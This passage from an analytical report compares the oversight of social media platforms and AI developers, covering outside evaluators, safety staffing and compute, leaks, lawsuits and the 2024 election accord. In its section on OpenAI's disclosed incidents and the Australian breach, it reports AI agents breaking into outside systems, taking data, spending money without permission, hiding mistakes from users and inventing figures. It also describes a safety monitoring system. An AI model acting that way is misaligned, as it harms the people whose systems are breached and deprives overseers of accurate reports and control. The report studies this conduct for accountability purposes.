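| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI approves staff; no payment | No shared standard | A handful of models and selected tests | Redactions; nothing on internal-only models |

The reply is right about access at Anthropic, because no voluntary platform scheme in the table gave outsiders access comparable to the daily working access of the six METR staff. It is only partly right about OpenAI, because the company's evaluators can examine technical records that GNI assessors would never have seen, but they have a much narrower remit.

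The objection about who chooses and pays the auditor applies almost as much to platforms. Even under the DSA, the platform chooses and pays its own auditor. METR and Transluce look better here because neither depends on fees from the company it examines, but they have other ties. Mother Jones reports that one co-author of METR's November report received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project. METR has since changed its rules to require anyone in that position to step aside.

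An evaluator that takes no money can still lose its access, and Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know this. There is direct evidence that concern about access affects their work. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, investigated at OpenAI's invitation. According to The Indian Express, they stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually received. But they said the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report.

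The evaluators' verdicts still have some value. METR has repeatedly criticised Anthropic's reports, yet it has kept its access and even gained more. If the pressure makes evaluators milder, their criticisms deserve more weight and their reassurances less, as with the lenient auditor in the earlier example.

Platforms are clearly ahead of AI developers on standards. GNI assessors and DSA auditors each apply a common standard to many companies, whereas METR's October review tested Anthropic's own argument. Anthropic's standard also changes: the company had revised its thresholds for automated AI research and for chemical and biological weapons since its previous risk report. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that it is premature to talk of "auditing" because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and companies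 don't make standardised claims about it. Cotra works at METR, though the essay gives personal views, and has no obvious reason to understate what evaluators can do. Cotra wants companies to publish the underlying evidence so that researchers can develop proper standards.

The results on publication are mixed. METR's embedded team has stronger formal rights to publish than GNI assessors, whose full reports remain confidential. But the Oversight Board publishes its own decisions, and the civil rights audit shows that a platform could let severe criticism appear even when the auditors had no formal right to publish it. The DSA's most important advantage is that the full report reaches a public authority. Transluce's report goes to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can press the company to act but has no duty to inform the public.

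As thezvi observes, the four assessments in OpenAI's agreements also don't check whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. This is the most important question for judging self-regulation. By contrast, Anthropic has explicitly allowed METR to publish on Anthropic's practices, and DSA auditors must check the commitments in any code of conduct that a platform has signed.

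## Staff, money and computing power spent on safety

The evaluators now working inside AI developers may eventually check how much those companies spend on safety. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company wants embedded evaluators to monitor several of its internal figures, including how it divides its computing power. For now, the public has the companies' own numbers, a few outside estimates, and answers regulators have forced platforms to give.

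### What X had to tell Australia

In June 2023 Australia's eSafety Commissioner used the country's Online Safety Act to demand details of how X dealt with hate speech, including how many safety staff it had lost since Elon Musk bought it in October 2022. By the end of May 2023, X's trust and safety staff worldwide had fallen from 4,062 to 2,849. South China Morning Post's *Elon Musk's X tells watchdog it has shed 1,000 'safety' staff* gives the loss as 1,213 people, including contractors. eSafety Commissioner's *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff* breaks the cuts down:

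| Group | Reduction |
|---|---|
| All trust and safety staff | 30% |
| Trust and safety staff in the Asia Pacific region | 45% |
| Trust and safety engineers | 80% |
| Moderators employed directly by X | 52% |
| Public policy staff | 78% |
| Public policy staff in Australia | 100% |

The overall figure of 30% understates the change in one respect. Engineers build the systems that find abusive posts and select which ones human reviewers see first, so losing four fifths of them could do more damage than losing the same number of reviewers. The 52% cut in moderators, however, sounds worse than it was because it excludes those employed by contractors, who supply many of the moderators at large platforms.

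X's median response time to user reports also rose, by 20% for hateful posts and by 75% for hateful direct messages. The staff cuts are an obvious explanation, but X had also let thousands of banned accounts return, which may have given the remaining staff more to do.

X would probably not have published this breakdown voluntarily. Even after a legal notice and two extensions, it gave some answers by the deadline that were wrong, irrelevant or seriously incomplete, and it corrected some of them only later. X still reported the numbers itself, though a company takes a bigger risk by misleading a regulator than by exaggerating in a blog post.

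### Moderators per user

Most other staffing figures for platforms also exist because of a law. The DSA requires very large platforms to report how many people moderate content in each official EU language. In the first reports, from autumn 2023, the totals for three platforms were as follows, with users rounded:

| Platform | Moderators | Monthly EU users | Users per moderator |
|---|---|---|---|
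| TikTok | 6,125 | 134 million | 22,000 |
| YouTube | 16,974 | 417 million | 25,000 |
| X | 2,294 | 112 million | 49,000 |

YouTube had more than seven times as many moderators as X, but only about twice as many per user. TikTok had far fewer moderators than YouTube but slightly more per user. These ratios are rough because English-speaking moderators counted in EU reports may spend their time on posts from outside the EU. X, for example, included its English-speaking moderators in its total but did not reserve them for European work.

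In May 2024 the European Commission said that X's moderation team had shrunk further, by almost 20% since the first report, and now covered seven EU languages instead of 11.

Later comparisons should be easier, because reports published since February 2026 follow a common template that lists a platform's own moderators separately from outside ones. The template also includes error rates for automated moderation. Error rates matter more each year as software replaces reviewers, because readers cannot tell from a falling headcount whether the software moderates as well as the people it replaced.

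### Moderators per post in each language

A platform can have many moderators overall and still have none who can read Greek. In *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms*, Tonneau and colleagues (2025) used the DSA reports to look for such gaps at YouTube, Meta, TikTok, X, Snapchat and LinkedIn. They averaged each platform's moderator counts from reports published between summer 2023 and autumn 2024, and treated an EU language as having no moderators if the platform did not list it.

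YouTube, Meta and TikTok had at least some moderators for nearly every official EU language. X had none for the national languages of about 16 million of its EU users, LinkedIn for about 8 million and Snapchat for about 7 million. Some of these users post in English, and moderators can use machine translation, so not all of them lacked moderation. But insults and threats often depend on slang or local politics, which translation software handles badly.

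For X and YouTube, the study also estimated how much content there was in each language, using 375 million tweets and a random sample of about 26,000 videos. Dividing the number of moderators by the amount of content changes the results considerably. X had about as many moderators for Italian as for Bulgarian, though its users posted 78 times as much in Italian. Bulgarian was one of only two languages for which X had more moderators, relative to content, than it had for English. X's first report listed just two Bulgarian-speaking moderators, but the language ranked high because there was so little Bulgarian content on the platform.

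On average, Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic had 55% as many moderators per unit of content as English on YouTube, and 7.5% as many on X. These figures depend partly on which moderators the companies counted in their reports for the EU. If a platform left out moderators who work only on Latin American posts, its coverage of Spanish was better than the study suggests, but only a very large omission would explain the figure for X.

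The amount of content in each language is a better denominator than the number of users for judging moderation, because moderators review posts and some users post nothing. Tonneau and colleagues had to estimate this amount because the DSA does not require platforms to publish it.

### How many people work on AI safety?

No law requires AI developers to count their safety staff in this way. In a March Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) gave "a rough estimate" for the leading companies. According to *Safety's rounding error*, an anonymous summary of the column published by Mentat, Olson counted about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4% of the four companies' more than 11,000 employees.

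Mentat notes that the method behind the count is undisclosed and that staffing varies widely around the average, with about 200 safety staff at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. That leaves roughly 170 at Anthropic and Google DeepMind combined.

The definition of "full-time" could change the result a good deal. If a tenth of the other employees, about 1,060 people, each spent one day a week on safety, their work would equal that of another 212 full-time staff and raise the share from 3.4% to 5.3%. The share also depends on which employees are counted in the total, since Google DeepMind employs scientists who work on subjects such as protein structure and have little to do with chatbots. Even so, these adjustments would not make safety staff a large part of the workforce.

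Headcounts also go out of date quickly. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, reported a former researcher's estimate that nearly half of the company's staff working on the long-term safety of advanced AI had left by August 2024. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that documented workweeks on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, as the company hired people and existing researchers changed projects. Growth sped up after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July.

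Workweeks are a better measure than job titles because they include people who work on safety part of the time. But a 77% increase could take a company from 100 workweeks to 177 or from 1,000 to 1,770. OpenAI says the absolute increase was larger than in any other major research area, which rules out a trivial increase. Safety's share of research could still have fallen if the other areas together grew faster.

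Anyone can count a company's published papers and sort them by topic, but the result will usually overstate safety's share of its research, because companies keep secret most of the research that improves their best models and have less commercial reason to hide safety work. The counts also depend on which sources are included. A count of the articles on Anthropic's main website would miss many of its safety papers, which appear only on a separate alignment blog, and a count for Google DeepMind would include a great deal of science unrelated to language models.

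### Twenty percent of what?

OpenAI made the best-known promise of resources for AI safety in July 2023. It set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI far more capable than themselves, and promised the team 20% of "the compute [computing power] we've secured to date" over four years.

The promise was less generous than it sounded because it covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured "to date", meaning by July 2023. If the company's capacity later grew tenfold, a fifth of the 2023 capacity would be only 2% of the new total. It was also unclear whether the team would get a fifth of the 2023 capacity in each of the four years or a fifth of one year's worth spread over all four, which would be 5% of that capacity a year.

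Fortune (2024), drawing on earlier reporting by its journalist Jeremy Kahn, says OpenAI never gave the team the resources it had promised. OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after announcing it, when both of its leaders had resigned. The evidence about computing power comes from Kahn's sources, not published accounts, so outsiders can't calculate how much the team received.

The same percentage appeared again in August 2026, with a different meaning. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI introduced a system that monitors its models during risky research work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that the system adds about 20% to the computing power used by the work it covers, and that OpenAI will not pass the cost on to customers. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* explains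 that this does not mean OpenAI devotes 20% of its chips, budget or researchers to alignment. If the monitored work took up 30% of the company's computing power, for example, monitoring it would take another 6%.

The monitoring still uses resources. OpenAI requires it for reinforcement learning and for tests in which models use tools, for models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol. Detectors that need little computing power examine the model's internal activity as it produces each token, and pass suspicious cases to AI agents for closer study. The system does not fulfil the 2023 promise, because that promise was for research into controlling future models.

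Anthropic has published a figure closer to the 2023 promise. According to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic's work on next-generation AI*, safety work used about 6% of the company's AI research computing power in a sample week in July 2026. The share was 12% for research carried out by AI itself. Anthropic calls these figures conservative because, when work advanced safety and capability equally, it counted that work as capability work.

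That rule is reasonable, but a company using the opposite rule could report a much higher share for the same research. The week measured may also be unusual, especially if a large training run started or finished in it. Still, Anthropic gave a numerator, a denominator and a rule for doubtful cases, which is more than OpenAI did in 2023.

OpenAI's 20% and Anthropic's 6% cover different kinds of work, so they do not show that OpenAI now does more than Anthropic. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a standard that would separate these kinds of work. Each developer would regularly report how much computing power it used to serve customers, run safeguards, make models more capable and do other research, and how much sat idle. An independent auditor would verify the report. OpenAI's monitoring would count as safeguards and most of Anthropic's 6% as other research.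 The auditor would still need a common rule for classifying research that improves both safety and capability. Larsen and Dean want this reporting as a first step towards slowing AI development, but the disclosures would be just as useful to someone who opposes a slowdown.

### Reviewing posts and researching models

Safety staff do different work in the two sectors, so their numbers grow for different reasons. Most of a platform's safety staff apply rules to individual posts. If users post twice as much, the platform needs about twice as many reviewers, or software that takes over some of the work. Olson's count seems meant to cover mainly people at AI developers who test models or change how their company trains them. When they fix a dangerous behaviour in a model, the fix reaches all its users, however many there are.

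Dividing staff by users therefore makes AI developers look worse as they grow, even if their models become no less safe. It is better to compare their safety research with their research on making models more capable, because safety research has to keep up with what the models can do. Anthropic's 6% is a rough version of this comparison.

AI developers also employ people to investigate fraud and ban accounts, work that grows with the number of users, and platforms also employ engineers whose improvements reach everyone at once. X had 55 trust and safety engineers left in May 2023, down from 279. Whether X or OpenAI had more safety staff depends on which X employees are the fairest match for OpenAI's roughly 200. OpenAI had almost four times as many safety staff as X had trust and safety engineers, but X's full trust and safety staff was 14 times the size of OpenAI's safety staff.

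### Meta and Anthropic compared

Meta and Anthropic have published enough for a rough comparison of spending. Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate in January 2024 that Meta had spent about $5 billion on safety and security in the previous year. Meta's accounts for 2023 show revenue of $134.9 billion, 67,317 employees and 3.19 billion people using at least one of its apps each day.

Anthropic has not published a comparable total. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that the company's draft prospectus for selling shares did not disclose spending on safety research. The draft states that this research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled researchers, and that its returns are unclear.

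It is possible to estimate one part of the spending. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks from AI* (2026) takes two figures for the first half of 2026 from the public filing: revenue of $16.3 billion, and computing and infrastructure costs of $8.95 billion. If research used half of that computing, and safety took 6% of the research, the cost was

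$8.95 billion × 0.5 × 0.06 ≈ $270 million

in six months, or about $540 million a year. The assumption of one half is only a guess, so the table also shows the most that this method allows, with all computing going to research. For the number of employees it uses the figure of about 5,300 that thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, takes from the filing.

| Safety spending | Meta, 2023 | Anthropic, half of computing for research | Anthropic, all computing for research |
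|---|---|---|---|
| Per year | $5 billion | $0.54 billion | $1.07 billion |
| Per employee | $74,000 | $101,000 | $203,000 |
| Per $100 of revenue | $3.71 | $1.65 | $3.29 |
| Per user | $1.57 | More than Meta if Claude has under 343 million users | More than Meta if Claude has under 685 million users |

Meta leads in safety spending, both in total and per dollar of revenue. Anthropic leads per employee if research used more than about 37% of its computing power. It probably leads per user too, but its users are hard to count because many people reach Claude through an employer or another company's product.

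The two ratios rank the companies differently because Anthropic has much higher revenue per employee. Spending per employee equals spending per dollar of revenue multiplied by revenue per employee. Anthropic took in about $6.6 million per employee in the year to September 2026, while Meta took in about $2 million per employee in 2023. Anthropic could therefore spend a much smaller share of its revenue on safety than Meta and still spend more per employee.

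The estimate for Anthropic applies the share from one week in July to the six months before it. It also leaves out the pay of safety researchers and the cost of running safeguards on customers' requests. Including them might put Anthropic ahead of Meta relative to revenue as well, if research took most of Anthropic's computing. Meta reported the $5 billion figure itself without publishing a breakdown, and the figure includes security work that Anthropic might not count as safety.

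Comparisons based on staff instead of money generally favour Meta. Zuckerberg told the Senate that about 40,000 people worked on safety and security for Meta, or about 300 for every billion dollars of revenue. Olson's count leaves roughly 170 people for Anthropic and Google DeepMind combined. Even if all of them had worked at Anthropic, it would have had about five per billion dollars of its revenue in the year to September. On the same assumption, Meta would have 59 safety workers for every 100 employees and Anthropic about three, although many of Meta's 40,000 work for contractors and are not counted among its employees. Meta would also have more safety workers per user unless Claude had fewer than about 14 million users.

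## Leaks, lawsuits and disclosed incidents

Leaks and court cases sometimes show what a company does when its own safety staff bring it bad news, which staff numbers cannot show. The best-known leak came from Frances Haugen, a former manager at Facebook (renamed Meta in October 2021). According to EPIC's *Senate Committee Hears Testimony of Facebook Whistleblower* (2021), Haugen gave internal documents to the *Wall Street Journal*, filed complaints with the American financial regulator, and told the Senate that Facebook had "repeatedly misled the public" about its own research.

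### What Haugen's documents showed

One slide from 2019 stated that Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook's head of research disputed the newspaper's account in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* (Raychoudhury, 2021) and released two of the research presentations with notes added. In its notes on an October 2019 presentation, Facebook warned that the study recorded participants' own perceptions and could not test whether Instagram caused harm.

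PhoneArena's *Facebook fires back after statistics show Instagram is toxic to teens* quotes Facebook's figures. On 11 of 12 problems, including loneliness and anxiety, girls who had the problem were more likely to say that Instagram made it better than worse. Body image was the exception, and the "one in three" figure referred only to girls who already struggled with it.

Facebook was right that the slides could not prove causation, and the figure is less alarming when calculated with the proper denominator. But the documents are good evidence of what the company knew. Two senators had asked the company in August 2021 for its internal research on young people's mental health, and its reply included none of these studies.

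Other files concerned hate speech. Facebook had told the public that, of the hate speech it removed, its software found about 97% before any user reported it. Internal estimates were that the company acted on 3% to 5% of all hate speech. Both figures can be correct. If users post 10,000 hateful messages and Facebook removes 400, of which software found 388, the public figure is 97% and the internal one is 4%. Facebook replied that the better measure was how often people saw hate speech, which was about five times in every 10,000 views and had fallen by almost half in nine months. That measure is closer to an outcome than the other two, though it was also self-reported.

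The documents also covered Facebook's 2018 change to show people more posts from friends and family. Its researchers warned that the new ranking rewarded angry posts, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Mark Zuckerberg resisted some proposed fixes because they might reduce how much people interacted. *Written Testimony of David Evan Harris* (Harris, 2024), by a former employee, presents the same change as restraint. Harris told senators that Facebook voluntarily cut back viral videos and TikTok gained the viewers. Both accounts can be true, since a company can accept one loss of engagement and refuse the next. Harris concludes that voluntary self-regulation "is a myth", but his example supports only the narrower point that restraint is hard to sustain when a rival does not share it.

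### Later leaks and court files

In November 2025 Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on internal Meta documents about fraud. In late 2024 the company had projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. It banned advertisers only if its software estimated at least a 95% chance that they were committing fraud, and charged other suspicious advertisers more. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted advertisers could not take action that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million.

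Meta called the 10% estimate rough and too broad, saying it included many legitimate advertisements, but did not give a corrected figure. It also denied that 0.15% was a hard limit, and said user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months. The revenue limit is more revealing than the 10% estimate because it doesn't depend on how one defines a scam. If Meta applied the limit even loosely, it had set an amount of lost revenue above which it would tolerate suspected fraud.

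Leaks may also discourage companies from doing research. In September 2025 current and former Meta employees gave Congress documents and said these showed the company's lawyers restricting studies of children's safety in virtual reality after Haugen's disclosures. Meta replied that the employees had picked documents to support a false narrative, and that it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in its virtual reality division since 2022. Its lawyers could still have blocked or narrowed the studies most awkward for the company.

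Court filings made public that November described a 2020 Meta study in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The company ended the project without publishing the results and later said the method was flawed. Unlike the 2019 slides, an experiment like this can provide evidence about cause. Its results could also mislead if participants expected to feel better, but outside researchers could have judged that themselves if Meta had published the study.

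TikTok has had fewer prominent leakers, but lawsuits have exposed its files too. In October 2024, badly redacted court papers from Kentucky showed that a tool for limiting teenagers' screen time had reduced average use from 108.5 minutes a day to 107. TikTok said the state had quoted outdated documents out of context. The National Law Review's *Meta Settles Multistate Child Safety and Privacy Litigation* describes a similar case at Instagram, whose head had publicly promoted a "Take a Break" feature. An internal document at a 2026 trial showed that 1.8% of teenagers used the feature. A checklist of safety features would have credited both companies despite these results.

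### The trials of 2026

| Case | Outcome |
|---|---|
| New Mexico against Meta, child safety | In March a jury found that Meta had misled users about young people's safety. Penalties of $375 million, then $567 million for a fund for teenage mental health |
| A 20-year-old Californian against Meta and YouTube | In March a jury found both negligent and awarded $6 million. Both companies have appealed |
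| Group of states against Meta, child safety | Settled in August, during the trial, for up to $17 billion; later reports say $18 billion |
| New Mexico against Meta, privacy and other public claims | Jury found against Meta in September; $25 billion penalty in October. Meta says it will appeal |
| Two teenagers against Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube | All four companies had settled by 2 November |

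In the California case, jurors found that Meta and Google knew or should have known that their services endangered minors, according to The Standard's *US jury finds Meta, YouTube liable in social media addiction trial*. Meta replied that teenage mental health "cannot be linked to a single app". Google said that YouTube was a streaming platform, not a social media site. The verdict concerns one plaintiff, so it cannot show how many other users the companies harmed.

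New Mexico's privacy case is the closest a court has come to coding a company's promises. *Meta ordered to pay $25bn to New Mexico* (2026) reports that jurors considered 29 public statements by Facebook and its leaders and found 26 misleading. This 90% rate can't be generalized to all of Facebook's statements, because the state chose which ones to challenge. The jury also counted more than 43 million violations, but it based that number on how many people each statement had reached, so it is a poor measure of how many claims were false.

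The court found that Facebook had committed to telling users when an app misused their data and had deliberately failed to do so, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta hit with $25-billion penalty for misleading Facebook users about data privacy* (2026). Researchers who rely on public documents usually cannot establish that much. Meta argued that it does not sell user data and that the state had not proved that anyone was misled.

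A settlement is weaker evidence than a verdict, because companies also settle to avoid cost and publicity. Meta denied the states' allegations when it settled. But the trial had already produced the document about "Take a Break" and testimony from Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director, who said internal research found that young users had harmful experiences far more often than the company disclosed. Meta had earlier responded to Béjar that user surveys and counts of rule-breaking posts measure different things. That is true, since a cruel remark may not break any rule, but it is also a good reason to publish both.

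Meta's child safety settlement with the states replaces some voluntary safeguards with enforceable ones. Meta must set a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18, and an independent auditor can report directly to the states. WYSO's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) reports that the limit falls to one hour if YouTube, TikTok and Snap accept similar terms, apparently because Meta wanted protection against rivals that do less, even under a legal settlement.

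The last case in the table ended in settlements, without a verdict. The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026) reports that the case was meant as a test for thousands of similar lawsuits. Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026) describes the final settlement.

### OpenAI's 19 published cases

AI developers have disclosed many of their recent failures themselves, though often after someone else noticed them. Martin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour*, reports that OpenAI did not know its agents had broken into Hugging Face until Hugging Face told it weeks later.

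OpenAI knew about another episode but did not disclose it. In September, outside researchers described roughly 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki, which they had traced to OpenAI's agents. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the company admitted the next day that it had not disclosed the activity. OpenAI said the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*. The company was using a definition that nobody outside it had agreed to, so the lack of a disclosure did not mean that nothing had happened.

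On 16 September OpenAI announced a framework for disclosing incidents of AI misbehaviour and released six reports. Its disclosure page listed 19 by 16 October, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). Most of the incidents took place in May or June during training or testing. They included agents entering systems, taking data or spending money without permission, hiding mistakes from users and inventing figures. The last four reports all concerned incidents in June, three of which OpenAI did not learn of until August or September.

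The reports are valuable partly because they expose weak safeguards as well as bad behaviour by models. In one case, an automated grader marked some of an agent's unauthorised work as correct, which could have taught the model to repeat it. OpenAI says it has since improved its grading, blocked live internet access during training and testing, and extended its monitoring.

However, OpenAI warns that the reports do not show how often misalignment occurs, so the number 19 is not a failure rate. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) explains that the company gives priority to new kinds of behaviour and to findings that challenge its assumptions. OpenAI might therefore never report a failure again after first describing it, even if it recurs often.

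Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found that its models had broken into three organisations, according to Mint's *FTC launches probe into OpenAI, Anthropic over ‘rogue’ AI agents*. Meta disclosed one break-in and attributed it to a mistake by the outside company running the test. These numbers cannot be used to rank the three developers, because the companies ran different tests and searched their records in different ways.

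### The Australian breach and the FTC

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files on an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. OpenAI said no personal health data was involved. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, published by Information Age in November, reports that the government did not hear of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

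Judging the delay requires knowing when OpenAI discovered the breach. If it found out only in September, its monitoring had failed for three months. If it knew in June, it was not candid, and the government lost three months in which it could have checked its own systems. A useful incident report would therefore give the dates when the incident happened, when the company discovered it, and when it told the people affected.

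The Federal Trade Commission may obtain such dates. On 30 September, the day after the White House accord, the agency confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The Indian Express's *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* reports that the agency plans to demand information and seek testimony from executives. The agency had taken its first steps before the Hugging Face disclosure, which made the inquiry more urgent. Mint adds that the agency also plans to send demands to METR, so a regulator could obtain records that an evaluator gathered through voluntary access.

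Keith (2026) notes in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that by early October the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation. An open investigation is not evidence of wrongdoing, but it could reveal the kind of internal records that platforms have had to disclose in lawsuits.

### What departing safety staff said

Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman agreed that the company had much more to do and said it was committed to doing it. Leike also said his team had struggled for computing power, which fits reports that OpenAI never delivered the share it had promised. He soon joined Anthropic, a competitor, but his complaint about computing power was specific enough for OpenAI to rebut with figures, and it published none.

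That month Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Altman said he was embarrassed and that the company had never taken back anyone's shares. OpenAI then released former employees from the agreements. Because of these agreements, former employees' silence before then is weak evidence that they had nothing to report.

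In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking AI companies to let staff raise concerns about risks without retaliation. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and already had an anonymous hotline.

Former platform employees make similar complaints. Harris told senators that the two Meta teams he had worked on, for civic integrity and responsible AI, no longer existed. When Meta broke up the responsible AI team in 2023, it said that most members would move to its generative AI division and that work on responsible AI would continue. It is easy to confirm that a team has ended but harder to confirm whether its work continued elsewhere, so Harris's statement is weaker evidence of reduced effort than it first appears. Contented former employees also rarely testify, so the critics who do are not a representative sample of staff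 in either sector.

### Why a more open company can look worse

The number of failures that the public learns about from a company itself depends on three things:

published failures = actual failures × share the company detects × share it publishes

Suppose one developer has 100 incidents a year, detects half of them and publishes 80% of those. The public sees 40. Another has 300 incidents, detects a tenth and publishes a tenth of those. The public sees three, so the second developer looks far safer. OpenAI's count could also rise next year because of its wider monitoring, even if its models behave better. Punishing a company solely for the number of incidents it discloses gives other companies a reason to disclose fewer.

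Leaks have a different bias because they come only from companies where someone has the documents and is willing to take a serious personal risk. Meta's files are better known than Snap's, but that doesn't show that Meta behaved worse.

Older companies have also had more time to be sued. New Mexico filed its privacy case in 2021 and won it in 2026, and the evidence included an article that Zuckerberg wrote in 2010. ChatGPT was released only in November 2022. UA.News' *Snap settles lawsuit over alleged harm to teenagers’ mental health* mentions several lawsuits against OpenAI over ChatGPT's design for children, but few internal documents have come out of lawsuits over AI products so far.

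The table sorts this section's main cases by who revealed them. It also includes two older Facebook cases. In one, the consultancy Cambridge Analytica harvested user data, which led to New Mexico's privacy suit. The other is a hack that Facebook announced in September 2018 and at first estimated had affected 50 million accounts.

| Brought to light by | Social media platforms | AI developers |
|---|---|---|
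| The company | Facebook's 2018 hack | Most of OpenAI's 19 cases; Anthropic's three break-ins; Meta's break-in during testing; apparently the Australian breach |
| Employees or leaks | Instagram research; hate speech estimates; scam advertising; limits on virtual reality research | OpenAI's exit agreements; its undelivered computing power |
| Courts | Facebook's unpublished 2020 study; use of "Take a Break"; TikTok's screen-time tool | None |
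| Regulators | None | None so far |
| Outsiders | Cambridge Analytica | Hugging Face break-in; German wiki |

These are prominent cases, not a random sample, so the numbers in each cell mean little. Selection also partly explains the empty regulator row, since Australia's eSafety Commissioner had exposed X's staff cuts. The clearest difference is that AI developers announced many of their own failures, while employees and courts exposed most of the platforms' failures. But these were different kinds of failure. The victim of a break-in may notice it, which gives the developer a reason to disclose it first, whereas nobody outside Meta could have noticed an unpublished study.

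AI developers also appear to disclose failures sooner than social media platforms. Most of OpenAI's cases became public within months, whereas Meta's 2020 study took five years to emerge. However, researchers can measure the delay only for failures that have already become public. If an AI developer shelved an embarrassing study in 2024 and it also takes five years to emerge, the public will not learn of it until 2029.

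## Comparing social media platforms with AI developers

In 2024, social media platforms and AI developers signed the same promises and then had the same chances to report on them, which provides the most direct evidence for comparing the two sectors. The Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024) sets out these promises. It covers convincing AI-generated audio, video and images that fake the words or actions of candidates and election officials, or that mislead voters about when, where and how to vote.

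### One accord, 27 signatories

The signatories made eight commitments for the rest of 2024:

1. Develop technology that identifies AI-generated content or shows where content came from.
2. Assess their models for the risk of deceptive election content.
3. Try to detect such content on their platforms.
4. Respond to it appropriately.
5. Share good practice and tools with other companies.
6. Tell the public how they deal with it.
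7. Consult civil society groups and academics.
8. Help the public to recognise it.

The accord loosely commits companies to "seeking to" detect deceptive content, and PBS's *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* points out that they did not commit to banning or removing it. WYSU's *Tech giants pledge action against deceptive AI in elections* (2024) adds that the accord largely described work already under way. A company could therefore keep all its promises without changing its practices.

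A year later the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute that wants stronger regulation of AI, checked what the 27 signatories had reported. According to its *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), the companies had three chances to report. Senator Mark Warner wrote to them in May 2024, the accord's website invited progress updates for September, and the Brennan Center asked them in December.

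For each chance and each commitment, the researchers gave a rating of met, partly met, or not met. They also used "not met" when a company reported nothing. They marked a commitment "not applicable" if a company's products made it irrelevant, as with content rules for Arm, which designs processors. They took every company claim as true.

Of the companies the senator contacted, 85% replied. Fewer than half sent a progress update, and fewer than half answered the Brennan Center. Companies that responded addressed an average of 66.4% of the eight commitments.

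A company's rating also depended on how it described its work. The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) explains that Google received "met" on public education for telling Warner about its information panels and a €25 million investment in media literacy. Google received only "partly met" on the same commitment for a vaguer sentence in its progress update.

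### A tie between the sectors

The Brennan Center published a combined rating for each company and commitment, using the best of the three answers. It did not compare the sectors, but grouping the signatories by sector makes a comparison possible.

Here, a company counts as a platform if it runs a social media service, and as an AI developer if it trains its own generative models. This definition of "AI developer" is slightly wider than usual because it includes specialists in images and voices, whose products matter most for this accord. Companies that do both have their own row. Subsidiaries that signed separately, such as Microsoft's LinkedIn, are classified by their own product. The counts come from the Brennan Center's combined ratings.

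| Group | Met | Partly met | Not met | Not applicable | Share met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platforms (4): LinkedIn, Snap, TikTok, X | 13 | 11 | 8 | 0 | 41% |
| AI developers (8): Adobe, Anthropic, ElevenLabs, IBM, Inflection, LG AI Research, OpenAI, Stability AI | 26 | 30 | 8 | 0 | 41% |
| Both (4): Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft | 25 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 78% |
| Neither (11): Arm, Gen, GitHub, Intuit, McAfee, NetApp, Nota, Trend Micro, TrueMedia, Truepic, Zefr | 11 | 14 | 43 | 20 | 16% |

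Platforms and AI developers fully met the same share of their promises, but AI developers left a smaller share completely unmet, 13% compared with 25%. These shares exclude ratings of "not applicable".

Some of the commitments suit one sector better than the other. The commitments on detection and response concern content on a company's own "online distribution platforms", yet Anthropic received a "met" rating on both for its usage policy and automated checks. The last four commitments apply equally to all the companies, and on those four alone the sectors tie again, at 38%.

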